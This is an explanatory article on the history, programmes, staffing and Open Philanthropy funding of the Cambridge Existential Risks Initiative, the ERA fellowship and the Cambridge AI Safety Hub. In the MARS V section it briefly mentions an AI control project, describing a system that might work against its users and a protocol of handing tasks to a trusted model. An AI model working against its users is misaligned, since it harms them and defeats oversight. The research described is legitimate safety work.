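# The Cambridge AI Safety Hub and the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative

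## Who founded and ran the Cambridge groups

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) are groups in Cambridge, UK, that prepare students and people early in their careers for work on threats to humanity's survival. Both grew out of EA Cambridge, the effective altruism group at the University of Cambridge. CERI ran a paid summer research fellowship, which by early 2023 had become a separate organisation, the Existential Risk Alliance, now called ERA. CAISH began in September 2022. It deals only with risks from artificial intelligence and runs courses and a part-time research programme in which beginners work under a mentor.

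Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them give priority to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The risks usually cited are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the same movement, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Both Cambridge groups work on field-building, which means bringing people into a field like this and training them, as distinct from doing the research itself.

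Cambridge had researchers who could supervise a training programme. The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies existential risks of all kinds, listed at least eight research associates and senior research associates in January 2025. Sonja Amadae directs CSER, which is now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. David Krueger, an assistant professor in machine learning, led a group that worked on AI safety and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In a profile for the university's Computational and Biological Learning lab, Krueger expressed interest in anything that might reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI, including work outside machine learning. When Hannah Erlebach (2023), CAISH's first full-time organiser, advertised for a successor, Krueger's lab was the only local asset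 that Erlebach singled out by name.

### CERI and the fellowship that became ERA

EA Cambridge had grown beyond the usual scale of a student society. A forum commenter who signs as Jamie B recalled a hiring round by "Cambridge EA CIC"; a CIC, or community interest company, is a British legal form for businesses that benefit the public. EA Cambridge's undated page *Our Committee* lists a community manager, Jim Buhler, alongside the undergraduate president, James Lester. It also lists Olivia Benoit, who had just finished a master's in economic and social history and who "primarily runs" CERI while helping with the activities of EA Cambridge, its parent group. Robert Harling, a former community manager also on the page, had gone on to direct the Meridian Office, a co-working and meeting space in central Cambridge where EA Cambridge held its events and CAISH would later work.

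According to ERA, Nandini Shiralkar founded it in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge, and its fellowship has run every summer since. But the organisers were still using CERI's name in 2022, so Shiralkar very likely founded CERI, or its fellowship, and ERA now uses its later name for that earlier period too. It is unclear whether anyone else founded the wider student network with her.

The Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning, which existed in 2021, was probably the fellowship's first round under another name, though there is no direct statement that the two were the same. The link rests partly on the edit history of the entry on CERI at the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. An early version cited the 2021 programme's list of frequently asked questions as a source, which suggests that someone who knew CERI thought the programme relevant to it. An editor later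 replaced that citation with a collection of posts from CERI's 2022 fellowship. The link is also consistent with ERA's claim to have run a fellowship in the summer of 2021.

The record is firm from 2022. CERI (2022) invited applications by 3 April for a paid ten-week fellowship in Cambridge between July and September. Four days before that deadline, Will Aldred (2022) published *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview*, which introduced the fellowship's research stream for projects that didn't fit the other four (AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change). Aldred was looking for mentors as well as fellows. ERA now lists Aldred among its past research managers, the staff who keep a fellow's project on track while a mentor advises on its content. So Aldred helped run the 2022 fellowship, but nothing suggests that Aldred led CERI.

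By the following spring the fellowship had a new name. On 24 March 2023 Gideon Futerman (2023) announced in *Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship*, a post to a geoengineering mailing list, that the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) was taking applications. Shiralkar posted the general announcement, which described the fellowship as "previously known as the CERI Fellowship" (ERA, 2023). The new round lasted eight weeks, from 3 July to 25 August, whereas CERI's had lasted ten. The application form was on the careers site of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the same movement, so ERA seems to have relied on it for at least that part of its administration.

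The organisers did not publicly explain why the fellowship left CERI. In 2023, ERA described its mission as reducing "the probability of an existential catastrophe", which is also CERI's purpose, so a disagreement over aims seems unlikely. A paid programme with staff, a budget and fellows from abroad may have been too much for a student network to run, though this is a guess.

It is also uncertain whether CERI continued without its fellowship. The EA Forum describes ERA as "formerly the research fellowship side" of CERI, which implies that CERI also had a student body with its own meetings, presumably the one Benoit ran. Her entry on the committee page doesn't show whether that body outlasted the split, because the page is undated and could be from before or after it. The forum's editors turned CERI's entry into ERA's instead of keeping one for each, which suggests that CERI did not survive,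 since people tend to do this when the older organization has stopped mattering. EA Cambridge certainly survived, because Meridian's events calendar for autumn 2025 includes a social evening for EA Cambridge's fellowships that term.

Shiralkar, Harling and Benoit went with the fellowship, and in December 2024 ERA listed them as founder, associate director and programme manager, respectively. It also listed an operations manager, Stephen Robcraft, and five research managers. One of the research managers, Fazl Barez, was also affiliated with both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Krueger's lab, the clearest personal tie between the fellowship and the university's own researchers. ERA narrowed its work to AI safety and governance in 2024 but has since resumed work on biosecurity.

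The staff has since tripled, to eleven people on the programmes team and sixteen research managers. Shiralkar is still listed as founder, but Harling and Benoit are no longer listed. The programme director is now Jonathan Dannevig, who has a Harvard MBA and fifteen years in consulting, business and international policy, and the director of operations, Marcus Norton, is a former corporate lawyer. The organisation began about five years ago as an undergraduate's project and now employs mid-career managers. CAISH started a year later and developed differently.

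### The Cambridge AI Safety Hub

Erlebach's handover notice of July 2023 gives the month CAISH began but not the names of its founders. According to the notice, Erlebach had been the only full-time organiser until that summer. In its first year, the hub held two machine-learning bootcamps, ran a research programme of supervised group projects, and organised reading groups that followed the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. That curriculum had links to Cambridge. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run it, co-founded the training organisation BlueDot Impact and has also been a research manager at ERA, according to ERA's *2024 Mentors*.

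Erlebach was leaving "to work on other things" and wanted one or more people to take over from September. Whoever won funding from Open Philanthropy's University Organiser Fellowship could run the hub. Applications were due by 21 July and decisions by early August. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The hub had no board to appoint a successor and, as far as the notice shows, no employer.

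It is not publicly known who won it or who led CAISH in the academic year 2023–24, and this is the largest gap in the record of the hub's history. The hub clearly kept going, since by February 2025 it had two full-time staff and was looking for a third.

One of the two signed a job advertisement that month as Harrison (2025), co-director, and the forum account that posted it belongs to Harrison Gietz. Gietz had then been in the job for about six months, having started in late summer 2024. Sambhav Maheshwari was also a co-director around this time, and ran the hub's mentored research programme, MARS, before becoming a research associate at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *Sambhav Maheshwari* gives no dates for the Cambridge post. A "Sambhav" at a Meridian address was answering questions for Cambridge AI Safety Hub in July 2025, so Maheshwari was there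 by then, but may have been either Gietz's original colleague or the third person the February advertisement was meant to recruit.

By this time the hub's staff worked from the Meridian Office and were employed by Meridian Impact CIC, the company behind the office, which also gave them operational support. Open Philanthropy's *Meridian* (2024), a notice of a grant towards the office and its salaries, describes Meridian as a "collaborative space" that hosts events and fellowships. The arrangement meant that Erlebach's successor did not have to deal with visas and staff turnover alone, because Meridian offered to sponsor visas and would still exist after an organiser left.

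Justin Dollman became co-director in October 2025, according to the CV in *Justin P. Dollman*, and still held the title in April 2026, when he invited students at the University of Florida to apply to MARS (Dollman, 2026, *Summer research fellowship for computer science students*). The title implies at least one other co-director. A writer using the name dhaniya reported in *Two Buckets* having helped to run the hub in the first months of 2026, but gave no job title. In August 2026 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub still had an entry with the Cambridge Students' Union, which listed its courses, research programme and paper discussions. Dollman may have stepped down by then, having planned in *About Me* to return in "mid-to-late 2026" to a doctorate in political science at Stony Brook University in New York.

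### What the job was like

That makes at least four leaders in a little over three years, not counting whoever led during the missing year. The job notices partly explain the turnover.

In February 2025, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised for a co-director or deputy director to work forty hours a week at an estimated £45,000 to £56,000 a year. The post would start in March and end in June, according to Gietz's version of the advertisement, or in August, according to the hub's application form, *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* (2025). Both versions mentioned a "strong likelihood" of another academic year and stated a strong preference for candidates who could stay for it. The hub could therefore promise only four to six months of work. Four months at the advertised rate comes to between £15,000 and about £18,700, which is little to justify moving to Cambridge from another country. The hub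 extended the application deadline by a week, to 28 February.

The second notice followed on 22 July 2025, with ten days to apply. Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) advertised for a "Technical AI Safety Programme Manager", although it still invited people to join its leadership in the headline. The manager would help to run MARS and a programme for visiting researchers, design and teach workshops for students and professionals, organise speaker events and journal clubs, maintain relations with senior researchers, and have a say in where "talent, money, and time" should go as Meridian grew. Applicants needed a grasp of current AI safety research and some experience of running programmes, and they had to pass a work test. It is unclear from the record whether the autumn's new co-director came through this notice or replaced someone who left. Dollman's CV lists a first AI safety post in June 2025,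 four months before the co-directorship.

Gietz argued warmly for the work, describing it as varied and energetic. Gietz said it taught operations, strategy and people management, and built a professional network faster than expected. Above all, Gietz valued the freedom at CAISH to run whatever programme seemed likely to have the most impact, with "~no constraints". Gietz also argued that a field-builder often shapes the course of AI safety more than an individual researcher does, for instance by choosing which researchers to put forward as mentors.

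The last point is the best of these, and 80,000 Hours makes a version of it: an hour spent helping others into the field may yield many hours of research. But the argument holds only if the organiser stays long enough for the help to take effect. It also doesn't account for who has to deal with the consequences when the organiser leaves. The network Gietz described helps the hub only while the person who built it works there. A successor who arrives in September has to win over the same mentors again, a few weeks before the year's first programme. 80,000 Hours warns that university groups "easily fall apart without strong organisers", and reports that organisations across the field find good field-builders very hard to hire. It gives the example of Maheshwari's later employer, which received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but only a few from qualified people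 for the job of helping to run it.

CAISH survived the turnover in its leadership, though it seems to have suffered. It "has historically been disorganised and all over the place", according to dhaniya, whose remedies were better systems, a more professional website and an office people would want to join. The post does not blame turnover, and a small team with too much to do could be just as disorganised. Still, a hub that changes leaders every year or so has little chance to build up habits.

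The hub's freedom also means that its purpose can change with its staff. In July 2025 the stated goal was a "reliable pipeline from education to real jobs". Within a year dhaniya was questioning whether career changes and conference papers were the right aims. In the post, dhaniya divides recruits into two groups. A few understand the dangers well enough to set the field's direction, and dhaniya thinks they need reading groups, time to write and perhaps help in founding organisations. Far more are technically excellent but have no strong views on strategy, and dhaniya thinks the hub should give them computing power and a concrete project, then leave them to work. A reader objected that the division is too sharp, since technical people also need to think about what they are trying to prevent, and dhaniya conceded in a footnote that such a neat scheme was "suspiciously convenient". The strategy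 is defensible, but it is quite different from the previous year's pipeline.

The departures can also be seen more kindly, because the hub was set up to move students into AI safety and seems to have done the same for at least one of its organisers. 80,000 Hours thinks it is harder to move from field-building into research or policy than the other way round, but Maheshwari did it and now has a profile as a mentor with MATS, one of the field's larger training programmes. This is only one career, and the same record does not cover where Erlebach and Gietz went next.

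## What the fellowship and the hub offer

ERA's fellows work full time in Cambridge for two months or a little longer, while most of CAISH's participants study or do research in their spare time.

### The fellowship under CERI and ERA

For the summer of 2022, CERI offered fellows £5,600 for ten weeks, a free room in a Cambridge college, food, travel and a desk in its office. Shiralkar, who signed the announcement as CERI's founder, hoped to take 20 to 30 people and particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply. CERI judged applicants mainly on their essays and gave the strongest applicants a short interview. It helped fellows work out a project and find a mentor only after accepting them. It expected about ten fellows to work on AI alignment or AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

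ERA kept most of this design in 2023 but cut the fellowship to eight weeks. It paid fellows about £4,800 for the summer, a rate of £31,200 a year, and again provided free housing. According to ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*, 556 people sent in 631 applications over 22 days, some applying to more than one track. ERA interviewed 80 and accepted 31, about one applicant in eighteen. It had planned for around 20 but was impressed enough by the applications to take more and let some fellows work remotely. Nineteen of the 31 came from the United States or the UK.

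ERA weighted the written application over the interview by five to three. It asked people to spend no more than two hours on the application, which it later called a mistake. The 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20, so anyone who kept to the limit was probably competing against people who had worked three times as long.

Each interview lasted about half an hour and used a fixed list of questions. The interview scores matched the application scores only loosely and changed the ranking considerably, which ERA took as a reason to keep interviewing. A commenter objected that ERA had interviewed only the top 13 per cent of applicants, and that among people who have all done well on one test, the scores on that test will always predict the next one poorly. The commenter thought ERA might not need interviews at all. That goes too far, because the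 interviews may still have picked out better researchers. To find out, ERA would have to compare the interview scores with the fellows' later work.

### Mentors, managers and the eight weeks

Every fellow has both a mentor and a research manager. The mentor, an outside expert, usually talks to the fellow for an hour a week and advises on where to publish. In a post for ERA, Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, who were both managers in 2023, wrote that a manager's job began well before the summer, with hiring the fellow, refining the proposal and looking for a mentor. During the fellowship, a manager met each fellow for an hour a week to discuss progress, obstacles and the next week's goals, and spent another half an hour preparing. The meetings helped to keep plans realistic and were supposed to prevent surprises, such as a fellow finding out that the existing code they planned to use did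 not exist.

Most fellows got considerably more help with the content of their research from their mentors than from their managers, though they rated the managers highly for encouragement, quick comments and introductions. Some complained that the managers were too junior. The survey was anonymous and most fellows answered it, but Räuker and Futerman warned that dissatisfied fellows may have been less likely to respond. ERA has since recruited more experienced people. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its managers are now active researchers, and many have been or may become mentors.

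The 2023 programme opened with two days of workshops, taught mostly by researchers from CSER, on subjects such as the history and ethics of existential risk and how to review literature. ERA held 34 speaker events, including a trip to Oxford, and paid for dinner when fellows met in the evening to discuss papers. Fellows gave the programme 8.4 out of 10 for what they had learned but only 7.1 for research skills, a disappointing result for a research fellowship. Futerman and Shiralkar attributed some of the gap to a lack of training in methods, and admitted that they had tried to provide it "rather unsuccessfully". Many fellows said the other fellows were the most important part of the programme.

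At the end, fellows present their work at a symposium and hand in something written. ERA accepts policy briefs, working papers, technical reports, code with tests, or the strategy for a new organisation, depending on the project.

### Why ERA narrowed to AI

In 2024 ERA dropped its climate change, nuclear war, biosecurity and miscellaneous streams, which together had attracted 333 applications the year before, compared with 294 for the two AI tracks. It suggested that applicants in those areas try a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago.

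ERA at first explained only that it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". A former manager of the AI governance fellows, evidently Moritz von Knebel, replied that this had also been true of AI in 2023, and asked what had changed. ERA answered that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers, who could serve as mentors and managers, and that it already shared the Meridian Office with CAISH. The more crucial reason, it said, was that its AI fellows had gone on to do well. Four of the six former fellows it had profiled were still working on AI safety.

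Neither reason is convincing. Von Knebel pointed out that the AI researchers had been in Cambridge for years, and that the AI fellows had been more numerous and more senior than the others, so they would have found jobs sooner whatever ERA did. A former manager of the climate fellows added that there had been only seven of them, and most had finished too recently for their outcomes to be judged. In one of the other non-AI groups from 2022, three-quarters of the fellows already had jobs or doctoral places in AI risk. The same manager also doubted that Cambridge was the best place for a programme purely on AI, because London has more people in AI governance, and Cambridge's strength was that people working on different risks met there.

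The same critic nevertheless gave a better argument for the change than ERA had. There are many more junior jobs in AI safety than in work on other existential risks, so a summer of training is more likely to lead to one. But many AI fellows would have entered the field anyway, whereas some of the other fellows had little background in existential risk and might never have considered working on it without ERA. The critic leaned slightly towards the change, which seems right if the aim is to fill jobs, but the case is weaker if the aim is to bring in people who would otherwise have done something else.

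### The fellowship now

ERA ran eight-week summer rounds in 2024 and 2025, and both a winter and a summer round in 2026. The 2026 summer round returned to ten weeks, from 6 July to 11 September. ERA offered three tracks and planned a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity for the same dates. The technical AI safety track covers research on the systems themselves, such as tests for dangerous abilities. AI governance covers regulation, company policy and international agreements. Technical AI governance covers the tools regulators would need to enforce their rules, such as a way to check what a data centre's chips are doing without exposing private information.

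The next round runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, and ERA closed applications on 13 September 2026. ERA plans to select 30 to 35 people through an application form, two rounds of interviews and references. Fellows can suggest a mentor, but their research manager makes the final choice.

The pay has also changed, though by less than it appears. Fellows in winter 2026 received free accommodation and a salary at a rate of £34,125 a year, or about £656 a week, according to *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a notice from Mansoura University for students in Egypt. Fellows in 2027 will get £10,000 for ten weeks, or £1,000 a week, but will have to find and pay for their own housing. The real rise is whatever remains of the extra £344 a week after rent. ERA's home page still says that it covers lodging, but the *Frequently Asked Questions* page addresses the question directly and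 says that it does not, so applicants should plan on paying rent.

ERA also seems to want more experienced people than it once did. CERI singled out undergraduates in 2022. For summer 2026, ERA said doctoral students, professionals changing fields and early-career researchers were likely to gain most, although anyone over 18 could apply. The winter rounds also favour more experienced applicants, because students have to interrupt their degrees to attend. After the programme, ERA offers the strongest fellows full-time, funded positions of six months or more.

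ERA now has six research managers for a programme called FASR, almost as many as for its main fellowship. FASR residents work on the security of advanced AI and on hardware that could verify whether countries or companies are keeping to an agreement. Three more managers look after the biosecurity fellows. ERA says more than 200 researchers from over 30 countries have taken part in its programmes since 2021.

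### CAISH's courses

CAISH's first bootcamp, from 2 to 10 January 2023, was for people with little or no experience of machine learning who wanted to do technical safety research. In *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK*, Barnard, Hardie and colleagues said they planned to use the first two weeks of MLAB, an existing course, and offered experienced mentors £200 a day to help participants through it. There were 125 applicants for 20 places.

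The second bootcamp ran from 26 March to 8 April. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* asked for some Python, basic linear algebra, and 12 to 24 hours of preparation. Participants spent their weekdays programming and built a series of models, ending with transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. The camp was free and included accommodation. Richard Ren, who attended the January camp, thought his time there was three to five times as productive as studying alone. However, the hub chose his testimonial for an advertisement, so it is unlikely to be typical.

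The hub's more recent lists of activities do not include bootcamps. By early 2025 its main course was the AI Safety Fast-Track, which fits more easily around a degree or a job. It lasts six weeks, takes three to five hours a week and meets in person in Cambridge. Participants begin with one to three introductory workshops and some assignments, and those who do the assignments well enough go on to a second stage. They then choose among workshops on programming or policy, taught partly by outside researchers, and must attend at least four to finish. The organisers said in Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* that they expected nearly everyone to live in Cambridge or London already.

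The Cambridge AI Safety Hub invites researchers from Google DeepMind, the university and elsewhere to its paper discussions. In the autumn of 2025 it held weekly socials, one of which included a talk arranged with a biosecurity group. That autumn, Meridian also ran a course in the university's engineering department on language models and AI agents. The hub describes its courses as a "pipeline" into its research, but people can apply to MARS without taking one, and the courses have probably supplied a smaller share of MARS participants as the programme has grown.

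### A round of MARS

The third round, MARS 3.0, ran in the summer of 2025. Applicants had to submit a form and a CV by 18 May and choose technical research, governance or both. The technical track required a background in machine learning or coding. Some applicants then took a coding test, did a written assignment or had an interview, according to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Participant Application*.

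Applicants who passed the first stage went on to a second, in which mentors, each with their own project, set further tests or interviews and picked their teams. The hub promised final decisions by 16 June. A good applicant could fail because no mentor wanted their set of skills. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub encouraged mentors to withdraw if they did not find "great collaborators". This spared mentors a summer of supervising people they had not wanted, but it meant that the number of places depended on the mentors' decisions.

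Everyone then met in Cambridge from 7 to 13 July. The hub provided accommodation and paid up to $100 towards travel within Europe, or about $500 for a long flight. Mentors were expected to give their team about ten hours that week. Mentors and earlier participants had broadly agreed that the week in person gave projects momentum. It was also the main difference between MARS and SPAR, a similar part-time programme. The teams then went home and worked remotely until late September, meeting weekly with their mentor and a research manager.

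The hub's form asked participants for about eight hours a week, but its announcement said 8 to 15 or more. Over the eleven weeks or so after the Cambridge week, that comes to roughly 90 to 165 hours. An ERA fellow working forty hours a week that summer would have worked 320. A MARS team of three could match the fellow's total, though it would lose some of that time to coordinating. The hub paid mentors $30 an hour but did not pay participants.

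### From MARS 2.0 to MARS V

Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*, which began in January 2025, was aimed mainly at participants in the UK, especially around Cambridge, Oxford and London. The hub organised coworking days for teams in those cities. Applicants from abroad were welcome if they could attend the first week and meet at times that suited Europe. Participants got £100 for travel and mentors £400. The round ended in April with research presentations.

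MARS 4.0 followed, running from 1 December 2025 to mid-February. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* says that the second stage of the application could include a recorded interview and up to two hours of work for each mentor an applicant hoped to join. The organisers expected mostly students and early- and mid-career professionals, according to the hub's *MARS 4.0 Mentor Application*.

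By its fifth round, in summer 2026, the programme had changed its name from "Mentorship for Alignment Research Students" to "Mentorship for Alignment Researchers", which suited the professionals it already admitted. It had also become international. The hub wrote to computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana and the University of Southern California, and to economics students at Columbia in New York. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told the Purdue students it would cover airfare, lodging, meals and visa costs for the first week, much more than the £100 of eighteen months earlier.

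It is uncertain where that week took place. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told mathematicians at Oxford that it would be in Oxford, "despite 'Cambridge' in our name", but six days later the Purdue notice still gave Cambridge. The Oxford notice is more likely to be right, because its writer had clearly considered the location, while the Purdue notice may have reused old text. There may also have been a week in each city, since Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026), an entry in an events listing, gives two possible weeks in July. The entry also lists two to four weeks of preparation beforehand, at least $2,000 of computing for each team, and a sixth round in December 2026.

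The hub advertised more than 20 projects for MARS V. Yossi Gandelsman offered one on whether language models know facts about their own workings, such as which layer one of their neurons is in. James Lucassen of Redwood Research wanted a team to work on AI control, which means getting useful work safely out of a system that might be working against its users. One method is to hand a task to a different model that people trust when the first begins to look suspicious. The most abstract project was for mathematicians, who would work with Pablo Villalobos on how agents reason about one another and how their separate reasoning combines into group reasoning. A team working a day or two a week for two or three months could probably settle only a small part of any of these questions.

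### Full time or spare time

ERA's terms suit someone who can set aside everything else for ten weeks. The stipend makes that possible for people without savings, and visa sponsorship lets people from most countries take part. But employees have to get leave, students have to take a break from their studies, and anyone caring for children or parents may find the move impossible. ERA no longer provides free housing, so fellows also have to find a short let in an expensive city, perhaps before their first payment arrives. ERA allows remote work only as an exception.

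MARS participants spend one week away from home and can do the rest alongside a job or a degree, so the programme is open to many people whom ERA's timetable excludes, including professionals who want to try safety research before giving up a salary. MARS is unpaid, which matters less at eight hours a week than it would at forty, but still rules out people who need those hours for paid work. For someone with a full-time job, fifteen hours or more a week takes up most evenings and weekends.

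The two programmes also select people differently. In 2023 ERA wanted fellows to propose their own topics and build new lines of research, so it chose the fellows first and then looked for suitable mentors. The hub starts with mentors who already have projects and lets them choose their assistants. ERA's approach suits people who arrive with a question and can defend it, but puts them at greater risk if the question turns out to be bad. MARS participants have less say over their topic but start on a problem that an experienced researcher has already judged worth doing, which is probably better for a first attempt.

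Some people will do both programmes, and neither guarantees that they can continue afterwards. With this in mind, Meridian and CAISH announced a one-week visiting programme for April 2025 to help people who had finished MARS, ERA or similar training turn their project ideas into fundable proposals.

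## Where the money came from

Almost all the known funding for the fellowship and the hub came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy formally recommended the grants, and most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The only other funder on record is the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which made two grants in 2021. The fund gives donors' money to projects that help the effective altruism movement grow.

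| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Funder | First amount | Revised amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | EA Cambridge | Pay for ten CERI fellows | Infrastructure Fund | $50,450 | – |
| Late 2021 | Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | Office, course facilitators, staff | Infrastructure Fund | $200,000 | – |
| March 2022 | CERI | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy | Perhaps about $740,000 | $509,543 |
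| January 2023 | ERA | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy | £815,760 ($1,014,116) | £661,720 ($822,620) |
| March 2023 | Cambridge Effective Altruism | Cambridge AI Safety Labs | Open Philanthropy | £21,200 ($25,239) | – |
| December 2023 | CERI | Student group expenses | Open Philanthropy | £39,270 ($50,006) | £24,551 ($31,263) |
| January 2024 | ERA | Summer fellowship on AI | Open Philanthropy | £809,000 ($1,015,101) | £611,738 ($767,585) |
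| September 2024 | Meridian | Office, events and staff for three years | Open Philanthropy | Unknown | £717,807 ($957,080) |
| November 2024 | CAISH | Programmes, events, salaries | Open Philanthropy | £164,884 ($209,765) | £298,384, given as $589,903 |
| Undated, for 2025 | ERA | Two fellowships and a conference | Open Philanthropy | £1,876,458 ($2,344,072) | – |

After the revisions, these grants total about $6.3 million, and Open Philanthropy provided 96 per cent of it. The fellowship received at least seven times as much as the hub. The total excludes research grants that passed through Meridian, because that money was for the researchers' own projects. It would also exclude any gifts that donors kept private.

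### The fellowship grants

The first grant was small and paid only for the fellows. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reported that it supported ten people through an eight-week CERI Summer Research Fellowship, which comes to about $5,000 each. The fellowship ran in 2021, already under CERI's name. Buck Shlegeris, who assessed the grant for the fund, thought the programme had gone well, "based on survey data and my rough sense of the fellows".

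A few months later the fund gave EA Cambridge's company $200,000. According to *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022), the main reason was that the group had set up AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that CAISH's reading groups later followed. The fund was backing the organisers more than any particular plan. Shlegeris considered the course very valuable and the people running the group "energetic, enterprising, and competent".

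Open Philanthropy's first grant, in March 2022, was about ten times the size of the fund's grant for the fellows. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for outreach projects that would bring in people "motivated to improve the long-term future", and CERI's fellowship fitted that description.

Effective Altruism Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* put Open Philanthropy's support at "nearly $750,000" by July 2022, citing Open Philanthropy's own grants database, but the only grant on record from before that date is for $509,543. A later version of the entry, Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*, gave a total of about $1,750,000 by December 2023. Subtracting the 2023 grant as Open Philanthropy first announced it, $1,014,116, leaves about $736,000 for 2022. Most likely, the 2022 grant was originally about that size and Open Philanthropy later cut it by about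 $226,000. A second grant that is no longer in the database would also fit the numbers, but Open Philanthropy mentioned only one earlier grant when it announced the 2023 one.

A cut would also fit Open Philanthropy's later reductions. It lowered the January 2023 grant by 19 per cent in April 2025, long after the fellows had left, and the January 2024 grant by 24 per cent, apparently in two steps. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* lists the original £809,000 and $1,015,101. Open Philanthropy at one point listed the same amount in pounds but only $832,814, so someone had updated only the dollar figure. The latest figure is lower still.

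Open Philanthropy did not say why it made these cuts. ERA may have returned unspent money or never drawn the last part of each grant. ERA had no shortage of fellows in 2023, when it took 31 after planning for about 20, so the original budget was probably generous. The revisions reduced the total of the first three Open Philanthropy grants from nearly $2.8 million to about $2.1 million.

The largest grant came later and funded two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance. It brings the fellowship's total from Open Philanthropy to about $4.4 million. Open Philanthropy described it as following "our April 2024 support", but the previous ERA grant on record dates from January 2024. This may be the same grant under a different date, or there may have been another grant, in which case $4.4 million is too low.

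CERI still had a student group with expenses at the end of 2023, after it had lost its fellowship, and it received a small grant of its own that December. Open Philanthropy reduced the grant by more than a third in September 2025. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* gives the reduced amount in its description but still has the old dollar figure at the top. The group probably did less than it had planned, which would be consistent with a slow decline after the split.

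### The hub's grants

CAISH had much less money, and at first received none in its own name. The £21,200 of March 2023 went to Cambridge Effective Altruism for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme in which experienced supervisors worked with students on research for several weeks. This was very likely the same programme as the supervised group projects from the hub's first year, and it looks like a forerunner of MARS.

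The hub then received no grants for twenty months, probably because Erlebach's successor had to get a salary from Open Philanthropy's University Organiser Fellowship, which pays individuals to run student groups. If no applicant succeeded, the hub would have no paid leader. In effect, Open Philanthropy was choosing who could afford to run the hub, though it may have thought it was only assessing an application. As a result, the hub's costs for 2023–24 are missing from the public record, as is the name of whoever led it.

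The grant of November 2024 changed this by paying for salaries as well as events, programmes, fellowships and retreats. Open Philanthropy raised the grant in May 2025 but made a mistake in the new figures. Its *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* lists the grant as £298,384, or "approximately $589,903", which implies an exchange rate of $1.98 to the pound. The rate for the original grant was $1.27.

The $589,903 is probably the total after the increase, and the £298,384 is only the increase. Subtracting the original $209,765 from $589,903 leaves $380,138, and £298,384 comes to about $379,600 at the original exchange rate. If so, the hub was granted £463,268 in all.

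This is an inference, and the same arithmetic allows another. Perhaps £298,384 was the new total, and someone added its dollar value to the old grant instead of replacing the old figure with it. The hub would then have received about $380,000, not $590,000. The first reading is somewhat more likely, because Open Philanthropy also got the pounds wrong when it updated the ERA grant, but only the funder or the hub could confirm which is right.

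Either way, the increase helps to explain why the hub could offer a new co-director only four to six months of work in February 2025. At the salaries it advertised, three full-time staff would have cost between £135,000 and £168,000 a year. The original £164,884 would have left little or nothing for programmes, so the hub probably could not promise a longer job until it knew whether it would get more money. The hub was hiring again two months after the increase.

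Meridian's grant works out at about £239,000 a year. The hub benefits through the office and Meridian's role as its employer, but other groups use the office too, and there is no published figure for the hub's share.

### What a fellow cost

The cost of the 2024 fellowship is the easiest to estimate, because the revised grant can be compared with a list of fellows. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists 28 people: eight in technical AI safety, eleven in technical governance and nine in AI governance. The list is undated but is most likely from 2024, because all three tracks concern AI, which rules out the earlier rounds, and one fellow had started working on AI governance only in mid-2023.

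Dividing £611,738 by 28 fellows gives about £21,800 ($27,400) per fellow. The same calculation for 2023, using that year's revised grant and 31 fellows, gives about £21,300, so the estimate is at least similar in both years.

Only about a quarter of the £21,800 per fellow was pay. ERA paid the 2024 fellows at a rate of £34,125 a year, or £5,250 for eight weeks. The rest had to cover housing, events, staff and the many months of work before and after the summer. Taking one more fellow would have cost much less than £21,800, since ERA would not have needed another director or another round of applications.

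The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out any money from other sources, any unpaid time from mentors, and the unexplained support of April 2024, if that was a separate grant. It also doesn't include what fellows gave up to come to Cambridge, such as a better-paid summer job.

The same calculation does not work for MARS, because the hub's grant also pays for its courses and events. It doesn't work for ERA's latest grant either, because that grant also pays for the conference.

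### Reliance on one funder

Open Philanthropy's money let the fellowship grow quickly. In 2021 CERI had ten fellows and about $50,000 to pay them. Two years later ERA had a paid staff and 31 fellows, most of them living in Cambridge at its expense. Few charities would have trusted an undergraduate's year-old project with half a million dollars, and raising that much from small donors would have taken time Shiralkar needed to run the programme. Open Philanthropy's money also let the hub run free courses and pay for participants' travel without finding a sponsor for each course.

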